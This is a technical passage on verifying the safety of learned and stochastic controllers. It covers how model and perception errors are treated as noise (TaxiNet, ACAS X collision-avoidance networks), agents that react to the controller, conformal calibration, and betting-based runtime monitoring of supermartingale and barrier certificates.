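for N samples and confidence 1 − β. At 99.9% confidence, this is 1.9 percentage points for 10,000 samples and 0.19 for a million. If f is wrong, the extra samples only give a more precise estimate of a law that mixes disturbances with model error.

### Perception errors as independent draws

A camera-based controller has a similar problem, because the camera's error depends on what is in front of it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from a picture. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course.

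Proving anything about the camera and the 24-layer network directly would be very hard, so the researchers replaced both with a table of probabilities. They divided the position into five classes and the heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures, and counted how often it produced each output for each true class. It classified the position correctly in 62.39% of pictures and the heading in 69.99%. When the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet's output was "straight" in 67.5% of pictures, "left" in 30.4% and "right" in 2.1%. The model of the aircraft then draws a new output from these probabilities at every step. Software for analysing Markov chains computes the probability of failure in a fraction of a second, for horizons of up to 30 steps.

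The paper explicitly assumes that the distribution of pictures stays the same over time and that the test pictures are independent samples from it. It describes relaxing these assumptions as important future work. The model also assumes that the answers at successive steps are independent, given the aircraft's true position and heading, but successive pictures show nearly the same taxiway in the same light.

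In the published table of probabilities, an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight receives a command to turn right in 27% of draws, mostly because TaxiNet misreads its heading as left. It is then to the right of the line and heading right, and a second right turn would exceed the heading limit. In that state, the controller commands a right turn in 3.7% of draws. If the draws are independent, the probability of this failure within two steps is 0.27 × 0.037, or 1.0%. But with the same table, it could be as high as 3.7% if the conditions that cause the second mistake also cause the first.

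Assuming independence may also make one of the system's safeguards look better than it is. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects pictures on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. It passed 82.1% of the pictures, and heading accuracy on those was 76%. When the check rejects a picture, the system takes another, and in the published model it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun causes the first rejection, the check will probably reject the next nine pictures too.

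A follow-up study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), split the pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. Many of the errors in the dark were the same error. When the aircraft was on the line and heading straight, TaxiNet reported that it was turned to one particular side in 621 pictures and gave the correct answer in 499.

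The researchers then computed the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the line over 40 steps. The figures are for the worst of the starting distributions that give the aircraft a probability of about 90% or more of being on the line and heading straight.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
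| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the earlier method, which pooled all the pictures. Its figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark. Watson and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any order of lighting conditions, so a user doesn't have to predict when the light will change. But their model still draws errors independently within each lighting condition, and a glare patch or a worn stretch of centre line could make TaxiNet repeat the same mistake even in bright light.

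### When model error can pass for noise

The best argument for treating model error as noise is that many small effects, each too complicated to model, can add up to something that looks random. Like model error, a computer's random number generator is a fixed function, but its output works well as noise. A wheeled robot crossing rough ground meets bumps in fixed places, but if it passes several bumps per time step, their combined effect at one step is little help in predicting their effect at the next.

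The 100-step example shows how quickly the error has to change. Suppose the error keeps its sign for a number of steps and then takes a new random sign.

| Steps before a new sign | Probability of reaching 50r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 25 | 75% |
| 50 or more | 100% |

Failure becomes about 800 times as likely even if errors repeat for only two steps. The increase is this large because nothing in this example corrects past errors. A controller that removes a tenth of the offset per step is much less sensitive to repeated errors. If the limit is set at five standard deviations of the offset under random signs, it is 11.5r for this controller, and a constant error holds the drone just inside it, at 10r. If the controller removes only 1% of the offset per step, the limit set this way is 35r, but a constant error takes the drone well past it, to 100r.

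Treating model errors as random noise is reasonable when no single effect dominates, the combined error changes sign faster than the controller recovers, and the error's distribution, given the state and history, is close to the assumed noise distribution. These conditions have to hold along the paths the certified controller takes, but a drone hovering in one place has the same model error at every step, and a delivery robot on a fixed route meets the same bumps every day. For the robot, a failure probability of one in a million could be an average over routes, and a robot on a bad route might fail every time.

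Training a policy in the model can also make the errors less random. Training favors actions that score well in the model, and some of them score well only because the model is wrong. The trained policy may therefore keep returning to states where the model's predictions are too favorable.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

The total prediction error does not show whether the error is random. Shulman's networks, for example, had an average position error of about 0.3 metres after one second of real flight. This could come from many independent errors or from a smaller error repeated in the same direction. How the error grows over time helps to distinguish them, because the total grows with the square root of k for k independent errors and in proportion to k for a constant error. However, lasting gusts also make the total error grow quickly.

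Repeating a manoeuvre separates model error from random noise better. Suppose a drone flies the same path 25 times, and at one point on it the residuals average 3 mm with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The standard error of the average is 1 mm, so the repeatable part of the error is probably between 1 and 5 mm. The engineer can correct the model for this part, treat the remaining spread as noise, and then check it with the residual tests described earlier. The flights should take place on different days, because a steady wind would otherwise look like a repeatable model error.

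To test a simulator, the engineer starts it from each measured state, applies the recorded control input, and compares the simulated next state with the real one. Restarting from the measured state at every step shows where the simulator is wrong, whereas a long simulated flight mixes together the errors from many states.

### Putting the error in a bounded set

An engineer who can't correct an error can leave it out of the noise law and give it a bound:

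x(t+1) = model(x(t), u(t)) + e(t) + w(t), where the size of e(t) is at most r

The verifier handles e the same way as the predictable part of a gust, so the certificate covers any pattern of model error within the bound, including a constant error.

Treating the model error as a bounded set instead of random noise requires a wider certified target band, and how much wider depends on how large the bound is compared with the noise. For example, the controller that removes a tenth of the offset per step might have a model error of up to 1 mm and noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm. If the engineer adds the model error to the noise variance, x² decreases on average when the offset from the centre line exceeds 11.7 mm. With a bounded set, the offset must exceed 17.4 mm, so the certified target band has to be about 50% wider.

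Perception error can be bounded in the same way. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats it as an input that can take any value in a given set, alongside the physical disturbance. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the more pessimistic assumption that TaxiNet's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. The aircraft in the paper's model could then fail after two turns, so a safety proof needs some condition on TaxiNet's errors.

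A less pessimistic option is to bound the probabilities of the errors. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give each detection probability an interval instead of a single value. The interval allows for limited data and for differences in accuracy between states that the model groups together, such as different distances to an obstacle. In tests on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, their models were conservative, unlike simpler ones.

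Intervals can also cover some dependence over time, since the analysis lets the probability take any value in the interval at every step. But an interval that covers only sampling error is too narrow to do this. For example, the 95% confidence interval for TaxiNet's pooled heading accuracy of 69.99% is about 69.1% to 70.8%, which contains neither the accuracy in bright light nor the accuracy in the dark. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore also measures whether the modelling assumptions hold in the deployed system, after verifying a set of models consistent with the data.

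### Learning the bound from data

A single bound for the whole state space has to cover the worst state. Engineers can instead learn a bound that varies with the state. If the model error changes by at most 5 mm per metre, and every state is within 0.1 metres of one where the error has been measured, then the error at any state is at most the nearest measured value plus 0.5 mm and an allowance for measurement noise. The limit of 5 mm per metre has to come from physics or an explicit assumption, because engineers can't rule out a sharp change between two measured states from the data alone.

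*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate model of the dynamics. It estimates the certificate's expected next value at each state directly from recorded transitions, so a repeatable push near a wall raises the expected value there instead of adding noise everywhere. The statistical guarantee assumes that the transitions are independent and that their starting states and control inputs are spread uniformly over their whole range, which a log from a working controller doesn't provide. The user can widen a set of possible laws around the estimate to allow for unfamiliar behaviour, but the guarantee then depends on choosing a large enough set.

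### Conformal prediction and new policies

Conformal prediction bounds the next error without assuming a shape for the error's distribution. Suppose an engineer has measured the model error n times. For an allowed failure probability δ, the bound is the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. With 999 errors and δ = 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest error, and the next error is within it with probability at least 99%.

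The proof requires only that the errors be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000, so it is among the 990 smallest with probability at least 99%. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and they remain so even if an unknown sensor offset makes them dependent by shifting them all equally.

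Errors at successive steps of a flight are usually not exchangeable, because neighbouring ones resemble each other. The engineer can get around this by using the largest error in each flight. With 99 exchangeable flights, the largest error in all of them bounds every error in the next flight with probability at least 99%. It can then serve as r in the bounded set, and

P(failure) ≤ certified failure probability + 1%

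Reducing the extra term takes many flights. An allowance of one in a million requires 999,999. The guarantee is an average over flights and conditions, so a bound that holds for 99.9% of individual steps could fail at every step near the lane's edge if the drone spends one step in a thousand there.

A new policy breaks exchangeability because it visits different states. Suppose the model error is 2x² millimetres at x metres from the centre line, and the calibration flights used a cautious policy that stayed within 0.5 metres. The errors in those flights were then at most 0.5 mm. A faster policy that reaches 1.5 metres has errors of up to 4.5 mm, nine times that maximum, and may exceed the calibrated bound on every flight.

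During design, engineers often use the error bound to improve the controller, which changes the states it visits. The guarantee then loses at most the total variation distance between the distributions of complete flights under the old and new policies. A distance of 0.05, for example, reduces a 99% guarantee to 94% at worst, but the distance can be close to 1 if the two policies regularly produce flights in different places. The safest remedy is to fix the final policy and recalibrate on flights made with it. Casablanca and colleagues note that no tools yet exist for verifying the safety of stochastic systems from data by conformal prediction, so engineers have to combine the calibration and the certificate themselves.

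## Other agents treated as random noise

A new policy changes the states that a vehicle visits, and it can also change how the people and machines around it behave. Unlike the wind, another driver, pilot or robot reacts to what the controlled vehicle does, remembers what it did before, and pursues its own aims. A noise distribution fitted to such an agent's behaviour may therefore stop being accurate as soon as engineers change the controller.

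Suppose a controlled car follows another car on a motorway. In the log, the car ahead brakes on 1% of steps, and the controlled car follows too closely on 1% of steps. The danger comes from both happening at once. If they are independent, the probability is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one step in 10,000. At ten steps per second, that is about once in 17 minutes. But suppose the driver ahead brakes because the car behind is too close, and for no other reason. Every step of close following is then also a braking step, so the dangerous combination occurs on one step in 100, or once every ten seconds on average. The logged braking rate is 1% in both cases.

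If the engineers then train a faster controller that follows too closely on 5% of steps but keep the old noise law, they will expect one step in 2,000 to be dangerous. If following too closely provokes the car ahead to brake, one step in 20 is dangerous, and that car now brakes on 5% of steps instead of 1%.

When the first controller is too close, the noise law gives braking a probability of 1% but the true probability is 100%, so the total variation distance is 0.99. At all other times the distance is 0.01. The average is about 0.02 per step, so under the coupling bound a certificate based on the 1% braking rate would guarantee nothing after 51 steps, or about five seconds.

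### Reaction, memory and anticipation

The easiest agent to model is one that responds only to the current positions, speeds and control inputs. Its behaviour then has a fixed distribution for each state and input, whichever controller is driving, so the methods for state-dependent noise apply. The engineer still needs data from every situation that the new controller will create.

An agent with a memory is harder to model. A driver who was tailgated a minute ago may still be annoyed. The engineer can add annoyance to the state as a variable, as with a persistent gust, but no sensor measures it, so the engineer has to infer its value from the driver's behavior.

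Pedestrians' behaviour can also depend on what they expect the policy to do next. Those who have learned that automated cars always stop may step out in front of one when they would wait for a human driver at the same distance and speed. Even a noise law that varies with the state and the control input can therefore be right for one controller and wrong for another. For example, making the car yield more readily could lead more people to step out.

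Logs can also mislead engineers about cause and effect. The gap shrinks when the car ahead brakes, so braking and close following tend to occur together even if the driver ahead never looks in the mirror. To find out whether close following provokes braking, they can compare the gaps just before braking begins with the gaps at other times.

### A neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions

All large transport aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a large table that engineers computed by optimising over a probabilistic model of the encounter. A neural network can replace the table, using about a thousandth of the memory.

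*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) computes guarantees for open-source networks loosely based on ACAS X. Failure means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The state consists of the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, and the last advice given. Once a second, a network chooses among nine options, from "clear of conflict" to a steep climb or descent.

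The method divides the states into cells, and a verification tool finds all the advice the network could give in each cell. The method then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, assuming that the network gives the worst of this advice in each cell and that each random outcome leads to the worst cell it could reach. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and splitting cells into smaller ones tightens it. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, splitting cells lowered the bound from 100% to 2.7%.

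The computation for the full problem took about ten days. It bounded the failure probability at 6.05% from the worst starting state, 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. The bound is 4.73% if both aircraft start in level flight. These probabilities are per encounter, not per flight.

The model contains two people, and both behave like dice:

| Person | What happens each second |
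|---|---|
| Pilot of the other aircraft | Accelerates up at g/8, down at g/8, or not at all, with equal probability |
| Pilot who receives the advice | Follows the previous second's advice with probability 80%, and accelerates the opposite way with probability 20% |

The other aircraft never tries to avoid a collision, and its accelerations don't depend on what the first aircraft does. Real pilots make manoeuvres that last. To reach a standard climb of 1,500 feet per minute from level flight, an aircraft has to accelerate upwards at g/8 for about six seconds. Six upward draws in a row have a probability of 1 in 729. If the other pilot instead sees the approaching aircraft, chooses up or down with equal probability and keeps to that choice, the chance of six seconds of upward acceleration is one half. This is more than 300 times as likely, and it is dangerous if the first aircraft is climbing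 too. (If the other pilot chooses to descend, the reaction helps.)

The model assumes that the pilot who receives the advice has a 20% chance of error each second, independent of errors in other seconds. Katz and colleagues describe this response model as conservative, and the error rate looks cautious, but the independence assumption makes long errors very unlikely. Accelerating the wrong way for five seconds at g/3, the rate in the model, moves the aircraft 134 feet, more than the 100 feet that separate a near collision from a miss. In the model, a run of five such seconds has a probability of 0.03%, but a pilot who has misunderstood the advice could easily fly the wrong way for that long.

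### Pilots who keep following old advice

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, built a response model with a memory. Earlier optimised logic had assumed that the pilot always responds in the same way, and they warn that departures from this assumption can make flights less safe. In their model, a pilot begins to follow the first advice with probability 1/6 each second. If the system then reverses it, say from "climb" to "descend", a pilot who is already climbing continues to climb with probability 3/4 each second. The chance that the pilot is still climbing five seconds after the reversal is

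0.75⁵ = 0.24

compared with 0.03% for five wrong seconds in the model of Katz and colleagues.

To give the pilot this memory, the researchers added the advice that the pilot is actually following to the state. The part of the model that describes vertical motion then has about 1.75 million states. A simpler version, in which a reversal makes most pilots ignore all advice, has 472,000. With the longer memory, the optimal advice also reverses a descent in more situations, to allow for the time the pilot takes to change course.

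The system can't directly observe whether the pilot is following its advice, so it estimates the probability from the aircraft's vertical speed and updates the estimate every second. A certificate has to include this estimate in the state, as with a wind estimator.

This model includes the pilot's reaction to the system but not the other aircraft's reaction, since the other aircraft again accelerates at random. When both aircraft carry an avoidance system, the systems can coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, and Kochenderfer (2011) shows how to do this. In millions of simulated encounters, his optimised logic had a lower probability of collision than TCAS and gave fewer alerts.

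Simulated encounters still depend on a model of how aircraft fly. Errors in that model could make the system vulnerable in use, so Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and Radecki (2010) examined how well the optimised logic performs when the model is inaccurate, in *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors*. Katz and colleagues leave the effect of other pilot models on their bounds to future work. Even an accurate model fitted to radar recordings describes how pilots fly with the current system, and they may respond differently to a new one.

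### Certificates for moving obstacles

The barrier certificates of Mazouz and colleagues for moving obstacles don't allow the obstacles to react. Each obstacle's next position depends only on its present position:

o(k+1) = g(o(k))

They note that one version of the method also works for obstacles that move at random, with o(k+1) = g(o(k), v(k)), where v is the random term. The controlled system's state x still doesn't appear in the equation, so the model can represent a ship on autopilot but not one whose captain changes course to avoid a collision.

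The table compares the time-independent version, which keeps the obstacles' positions in the state, with the time-varying version, which relies on a known schedule. Each number is the best certified probability of safety over ten steps.

| System | Positions in the state | Known schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, one obstacle | 22% | 81% |
| Oscillator, two obstacles | 13% | 73% |
| Simplified quadrotor, one obstacle | 21% | 95% |

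The weaker version is the one an engineer could extend to reacting obstacles. If the obstacle follows o(k+1) = g(o(k), x(k), v(k)), the combined state is still Markov, so the proof applies unchanged. The obstacle cannot follow a known schedule, because its motion depends on where the controlled system went. The engineer could use a separate function for each step and also keep the obstacle's position in the state, but the computation would then have to handle both the extra functions and the extra dimensions.

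### Choosing a repair

Each way of accounting for an agent that reacts replaces the fixed noise law with a different assumption. The engineer always has to check the certificate again after changing the controller, but some of these assumptions still hold.

| Repair | What the engineer has to justify | Does the assumption survive a new controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | The probability of each action, given the state, the control input and any memory | Yes, unless the agent anticipates the policy |
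| Stochastic game | A limit on how far a reaction can shift the noise law | Yes, if the limit covers reactions to the new controller |
| Worst case | A limit on what the agent can or may do | Yes, if the agent keeps to the limit |
| Recalibration | New data, and sometimes a limit on how strongly the agent reacts | No, the engineer has to recalibrate |

In the motorway example, a behaviour model would give braking a probability of 100% when the controlled car is too close and 0% otherwise. The verifier would use these probabilities to check the expected-decrease condition and would correctly find the close-following states dangerous. The pilot model of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer is a more detailed example of the same approach.

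### Games and worst cases

An engineer who doesn't know how the agent will react can treat it as an opponent. Chen and colleagues describe control as a two-player game. At each step, the controller chooses an input. The opponent sees the state and the input, then chooses that step's noise distribution from those within the allowed Wasserstein distance. A policy is safe with probability p if it keeps the system safe with at least that probability against every strategy of the opponent.

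The guarantee also covers agents with memory, even though the opponent in this game has none. The most harmful choice depends only on the current state and the time left, so remembering the past can't help the opponent do more damage.

Suppose the car ahead either doesn't brake or brakes at 5 m/s², and the nominal braking probability is 1%. If the Wasserstein distance is limited to 0.2 m/s², the opponent can raise this probability to 5%, because moving 4% of the probability by 5 m/s² gives a distance of 0.2 m/s². The opponent can do this whenever the controlled car is too close. If the car is too close on 1% of steps, the dangerous combination can occur on up to one step in 2,000. To cover a driver who always brakes when followed too closely, the limit has to be 4.95 m/s². But the opponent could then make the car ahead brake at every step, whatever the gap, and the game would be the same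 as a worst-case analysis.

A worst-case analysis needs no probabilities for the agent at all. For the motorway example, let both cars travel at 30 m/s, and let the controlled car react after half a second and brake at 6 m/s². If the car ahead can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the gap has to be at least

30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) − 30²/(2 × 8) = 34 metres

This is enough no matter why the other driver brakes. But if the car ahead hits an obstacle and stops at once, the last term disappears and the gap has to be 90 metres. Another driver may also pull into a larger gap, so the analysis has to cover that reaction too. If the limit comes from a traffic law, the engineer should add the probability that a driver breaks the law to the failure bound.

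*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) applies worst-case analysis to networks that replace the ACAS X table. The method finds every way an encounter could develop if both aircraft stay within set bounds on their motion, and the networks can be modified until none of these outcomes is a collision. Relaxing the bounds can lead to unsafe encounters, and Katz and colleagues give this as a reason for using probabilities. They argue that once the bounds are loose enough, there is likely to be some sequence of accelerations that causes a collision, and the system then fails a worst-case analysis however improbable that sequence is.

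### Recalibrating after every policy change

Conformal prediction needs no model of the agent, but it assumes that recorded runs and new runs are exchangeable, and an agent that reacts to the controller breaks this assumption. Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's path and plans to stay outside a safety radius around it, chosen so that the pedestrian stayed within the radius in 90% of recorded runs. Using this radius changes the car's route, the pedestrian reacts to the new route, and the recorded runs no longer represent how the pedestrian will move.

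Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, record the other agents' behaviour under the current controller, recalculate the safety distances, update the controller, and repeat until the process settles. They prove that it converges if a change in the agents' behaviour always leads to a smaller change in the next round. If each change is larger than the last, the process may never settle. The guarantee applies only to the final controller. In simulations with two and three agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

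Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, also protect the intermediate controllers. They add a margin for how much the pedestrian might react to the coming change of plan. Let r be the present radius and q the radius that the latest recordings call for. Let κ be a limit on how far the pedestrian's path can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius then has to satisfy

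new r ≥ q + κ × |new r − r|

If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 metres. Reducing the radius straight to 0.8 metres would ignore how the pedestrian reacts when the car suddenly passes much closer.

They tested this in a simulation in which the pedestrian moves away from the car but the prediction ignores the car. With the margin, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed within it at the target rate of 90%. When the researchers recalibrated without the margin, the rate fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered later. When they calibrated only once, without the margin, the radius was about 0.54 metres and the rate stayed near zero. (Leaving the predicted region doesn't necessarily mean a collision.)

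In a second test, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and no collisions occurred with any of the methods, including those without a margin. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in a group where every member did the same, so a change in one quadcopter's policy hardly affected them. The theorem does not guarantee the convergence observed in this test, because its proof requires κ below 1/3 and the test used κ = 0.6.

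The margin depends on the assumption that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in the pedestrian's path. This may not hold for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross, because a slightly slower car can lead them to cross instead of wait. The theory also covers only plans that fix the control inputs in advance, so a neural policy that responds to the pedestrian at every step needs a further argument.

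To predict the effect of a new policy before it is tried on the road, *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives more weight to old recordings that resemble what the new policy would produce. This works only if the old policy sometimes did what the new one will do, and if the other agents respond to the same action in the same way under both. Adaptive methods instead adjust the safety radius during operation. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests them when the effect of the interaction is hard to measure. But as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out for one such method, the guarantee concerns the average error rate over a long time, and the errors could all occur in the few encounters that matter.

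Guaranteeing a low failure probability also requires a lot of new data each time the controller changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aimed for 90% safety at 95% confidence and used 1,000 runs per round in the pedestrian test. For a failure probability of one in a million, their formula requires more than 1.5 trillion runs per round. The sharper formula that Binny and Dixit use reduces this to about three million, but the engineer would still have to repeat them after every change.

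## Monitoring a certificate in operation

Conditions can still change after the engineer has recalibrated and the system has entered service. Software can keep checking the certificate against the new data the system produces at every step. Giacobbe and colleagues (*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*) and Cao, Wu and colleagues (*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*) published methods for this in October 2026. Both methods test the expected-decrease condition rather than the noise law, so a change in the wind matters only if it affects the certificate.

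The condition concerns an average, so a single rise in V doesn't violate it, and a monitor has to collect evidence over many steps. Repeating an offline test after every step would create many chances for a false alarm, so both groups use a betting test. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) applies this technique to averages, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys the wider field.

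### Betting against the certificate

The monitor keeps a running total, called wealth, which starts at 1. It works like the money of a gambler who bets that V will rise more than the certificate allows. At every step, the software

1. chooses a stake between 0 and 1, the share of the wealth to bet, before it sees the next state;
2. computes a score, (change in V − allowed change) / loss bound;
3. multiplies the wealth by 1 + stake × score.

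For a RASM, the allowed change is −ε. The loss bound is large enough that the score never falls below −1, so the wealth never becomes negative. The software raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20.

If the expected-decrease condition holds, the average score given the history is at most zero. The wealth then cannot grow on average, whatever the stakes, so it is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, even if the system runs forever and the software checks after every step. Giacobbe and colleagues also cover the case where the condition holds at first and fails later. The probability of an alarm before the first failure is still at most δ.

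This argument uses only the mean of the score given the history, so the scores may be dependent and their distribution may change at every step. Cao, Wu and colleagues describe a system with i.i.d. disturbances, but their bound on false alarms doesn't require the disturbances to be i.i.d. If persistent gusts make V rise on average just after a gust, the condition has failed and an alarm is correct.

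### Three steps on a hill

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that starts 10 units from its target. On flat ground, it moves forward by 0.01 at each step or, with probability 1/4, slips back by 0.01. The certificate V is the remaining distance, which has to fall by 0.005 per step on average, exactly the robot's average progress on flat ground. Between distances 7 and 3, a hill makes slips more likely.

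With a loss bound of 0.02, a slip scores (0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = 0.75, and a forward step scores (−0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = −0.25. With a stake of one half, three steps might go like this:

| Step | Movement | Score | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slip | 0.75 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| 2 | Forward | −0.25 | 0.875 | 1.203 |
| 3 | Slip | 0.75 | 1.375 | 1.654 |

Two slips in three steps leave the wealth far below the alarm threshold of 20. On flat ground the average multiplier is 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 1.375 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. If the hill raises the slip probability to 1/2, the average multiplier is 1.125, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

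Smaller violations take much longer to detect. If the slip probability is 0.3125, the robot's average progress is a quarter less than the certificate requires. The monitor then typically takes about 390 steps to raise an alarm with a stake of one half, and about 300 with the best fixed stake, one third. Staking everything at each step typically makes the wealth shrink, even though every bet is favourable on average, because the frequent small losses outweigh the occasional gains once compounded.

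The time to an alarm also depends on the loss bound. The value of 0.02 relies on knowing that the robot can't move more than 0.01 per step. If the engineer knows only that V can't be negative, the loss bound at a distance of 5 has to be about 5, which makes every score 250 times smaller. An alarm would then typically take about 3,000 steps instead of 22, even with the full stake and a slip probability of 1/2.

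### Betting at the right moments

A monitor that bets equally at every step can miss a condition that fails only some of the time. In the earlier example with strongly clustered gusts, a drone at V = 2 had an expected next value of 3.4 immediately after a gust, but 1.6 averaged over all histories. Betting equally at every such state would reduce the monitor's wealth on average. If it instead bet half its wealth, and only immediately after a gust, its wealth would typically reach 20 after about 19 bets.

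The software predicts the next score from past ones to determine when to bet. Giacobbe and colleagues compare three ways of weighting the past scores: equally, by how recent they are, and by how close the system's state at the time was to its present state. If the weighted total is zero or negative, the stake is zero. Poor predictions delay an alarm but don't affect the bound on false alarms.

Wealth lost before a violation begins would also delay the alarm. The software therefore keeps some of its starting wealth in reserve and opens new accounts at regular intervals. In most of the experiments, the first account received 1/2 of the starting wealth, the next 1/6 and the one after that 1/12. An account that starts with 1/12 must grow 240-fold to raise an alarm by itself.

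*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies betting to the model instead of the certificate. In its example, an agent moves left or right along a line, and the model gives each move a success probability between 65% and 85%. Wind raises the true probability to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the agent moves equally often each way, the overall success rate is 75%, which is within the model's range, so a monitor that tracks only this rate would not detect the wind, but one that also tracks direction can.

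Monitoring the model can reveal a change before it affects the certificate, but it can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. With the mildly clustered gusts of the earlier example, enough data would justify an alarm about the model at V = 2, even though the certificate's condition still holds there.

### Heating systems, water tanks and learned controllers

Giacobbe and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated systems with a threshold of 20. They did 50 runs per setting, each lasting up to 32,768 observations. The table shows how many runs raised an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay in observations (in brackets).

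| Change to the system | Share of steps violating the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Random inflow to tanks, 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random inflow to tanks, 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
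| Feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

The heating results show the benefit of weighting by state. The condition failed at some temperatures but held on average over each run, so the other two monitors had little basis for betting. With a 5% loss of feedback, the condition failed at every step, but by so little that every monitor missed it in more than half of the runs.

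Even a successful detection may take too long for a short mission. At ten steps per second, 732 observations take 73 seconds and 3,043 take about five minutes, so a drone on a one-minute flight would usually have landed before the alarm.

The researchers also tested the 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates mentioned earlier, each under three strengths of disturbance. When the monitors checked only whether V rose on average, the one that used nearby states raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs, and each of the others did so in about 11%. When the monitors also checked for a minimum rate of decrease, these figures rose to between 72% and 81%.

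The 43.1% is not a detection rate, because nobody knows in how many of those runs the condition failed. The researchers had slowed the systems down and weakened some of the controllers to obtain longer runs, and they had not verified the certificates for the altered systems, even without the added disturbances. Alarms in the undisturbed runs therefore don't measure the false-alarm rate either.

For one linear system, stronger disturbances led to fewer alarms. With sensor offsets of 0.30, half the runs raised an alarm within 12,080 observations, but with offsets of 0.35 and 0.40, fewer than half ever did. Runs ended when the system reached the target, became unsafe or left the permitted region, so the stronger disturbances may have ended runs before enough evidence accumulated.

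### A robot arm with faulty commands

Cao, Wu and colleagues tested a stochastic barrier function B in the same way, with an allowed change of zero. The stakes in their test depend mainly on recent changes in B, and the weight of each change halves about every eight steps. They compared this test with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm when B reaches 1/δ times its starting value. The simpler monitor has the same false-alarm guarantee but can raise the alarm very late. If B starts at 0.1 and δ is 5%, the alarm comes at B = 2, twice the level that marks the unsafe set.

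The simulations consisted of 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with δ = 5%. On one system with a valid certificate, the betting monitor's alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state, and on another it never raised an alarm. On two systems with invalid certificates, its alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of the starting states on one and 79% on the other. For the simpler monitor, those shares were 18% and 24%.

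The researchers also tested the method on a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policy controlled a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The arm counted as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and ran each one 30 times. After an alarm, the software set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

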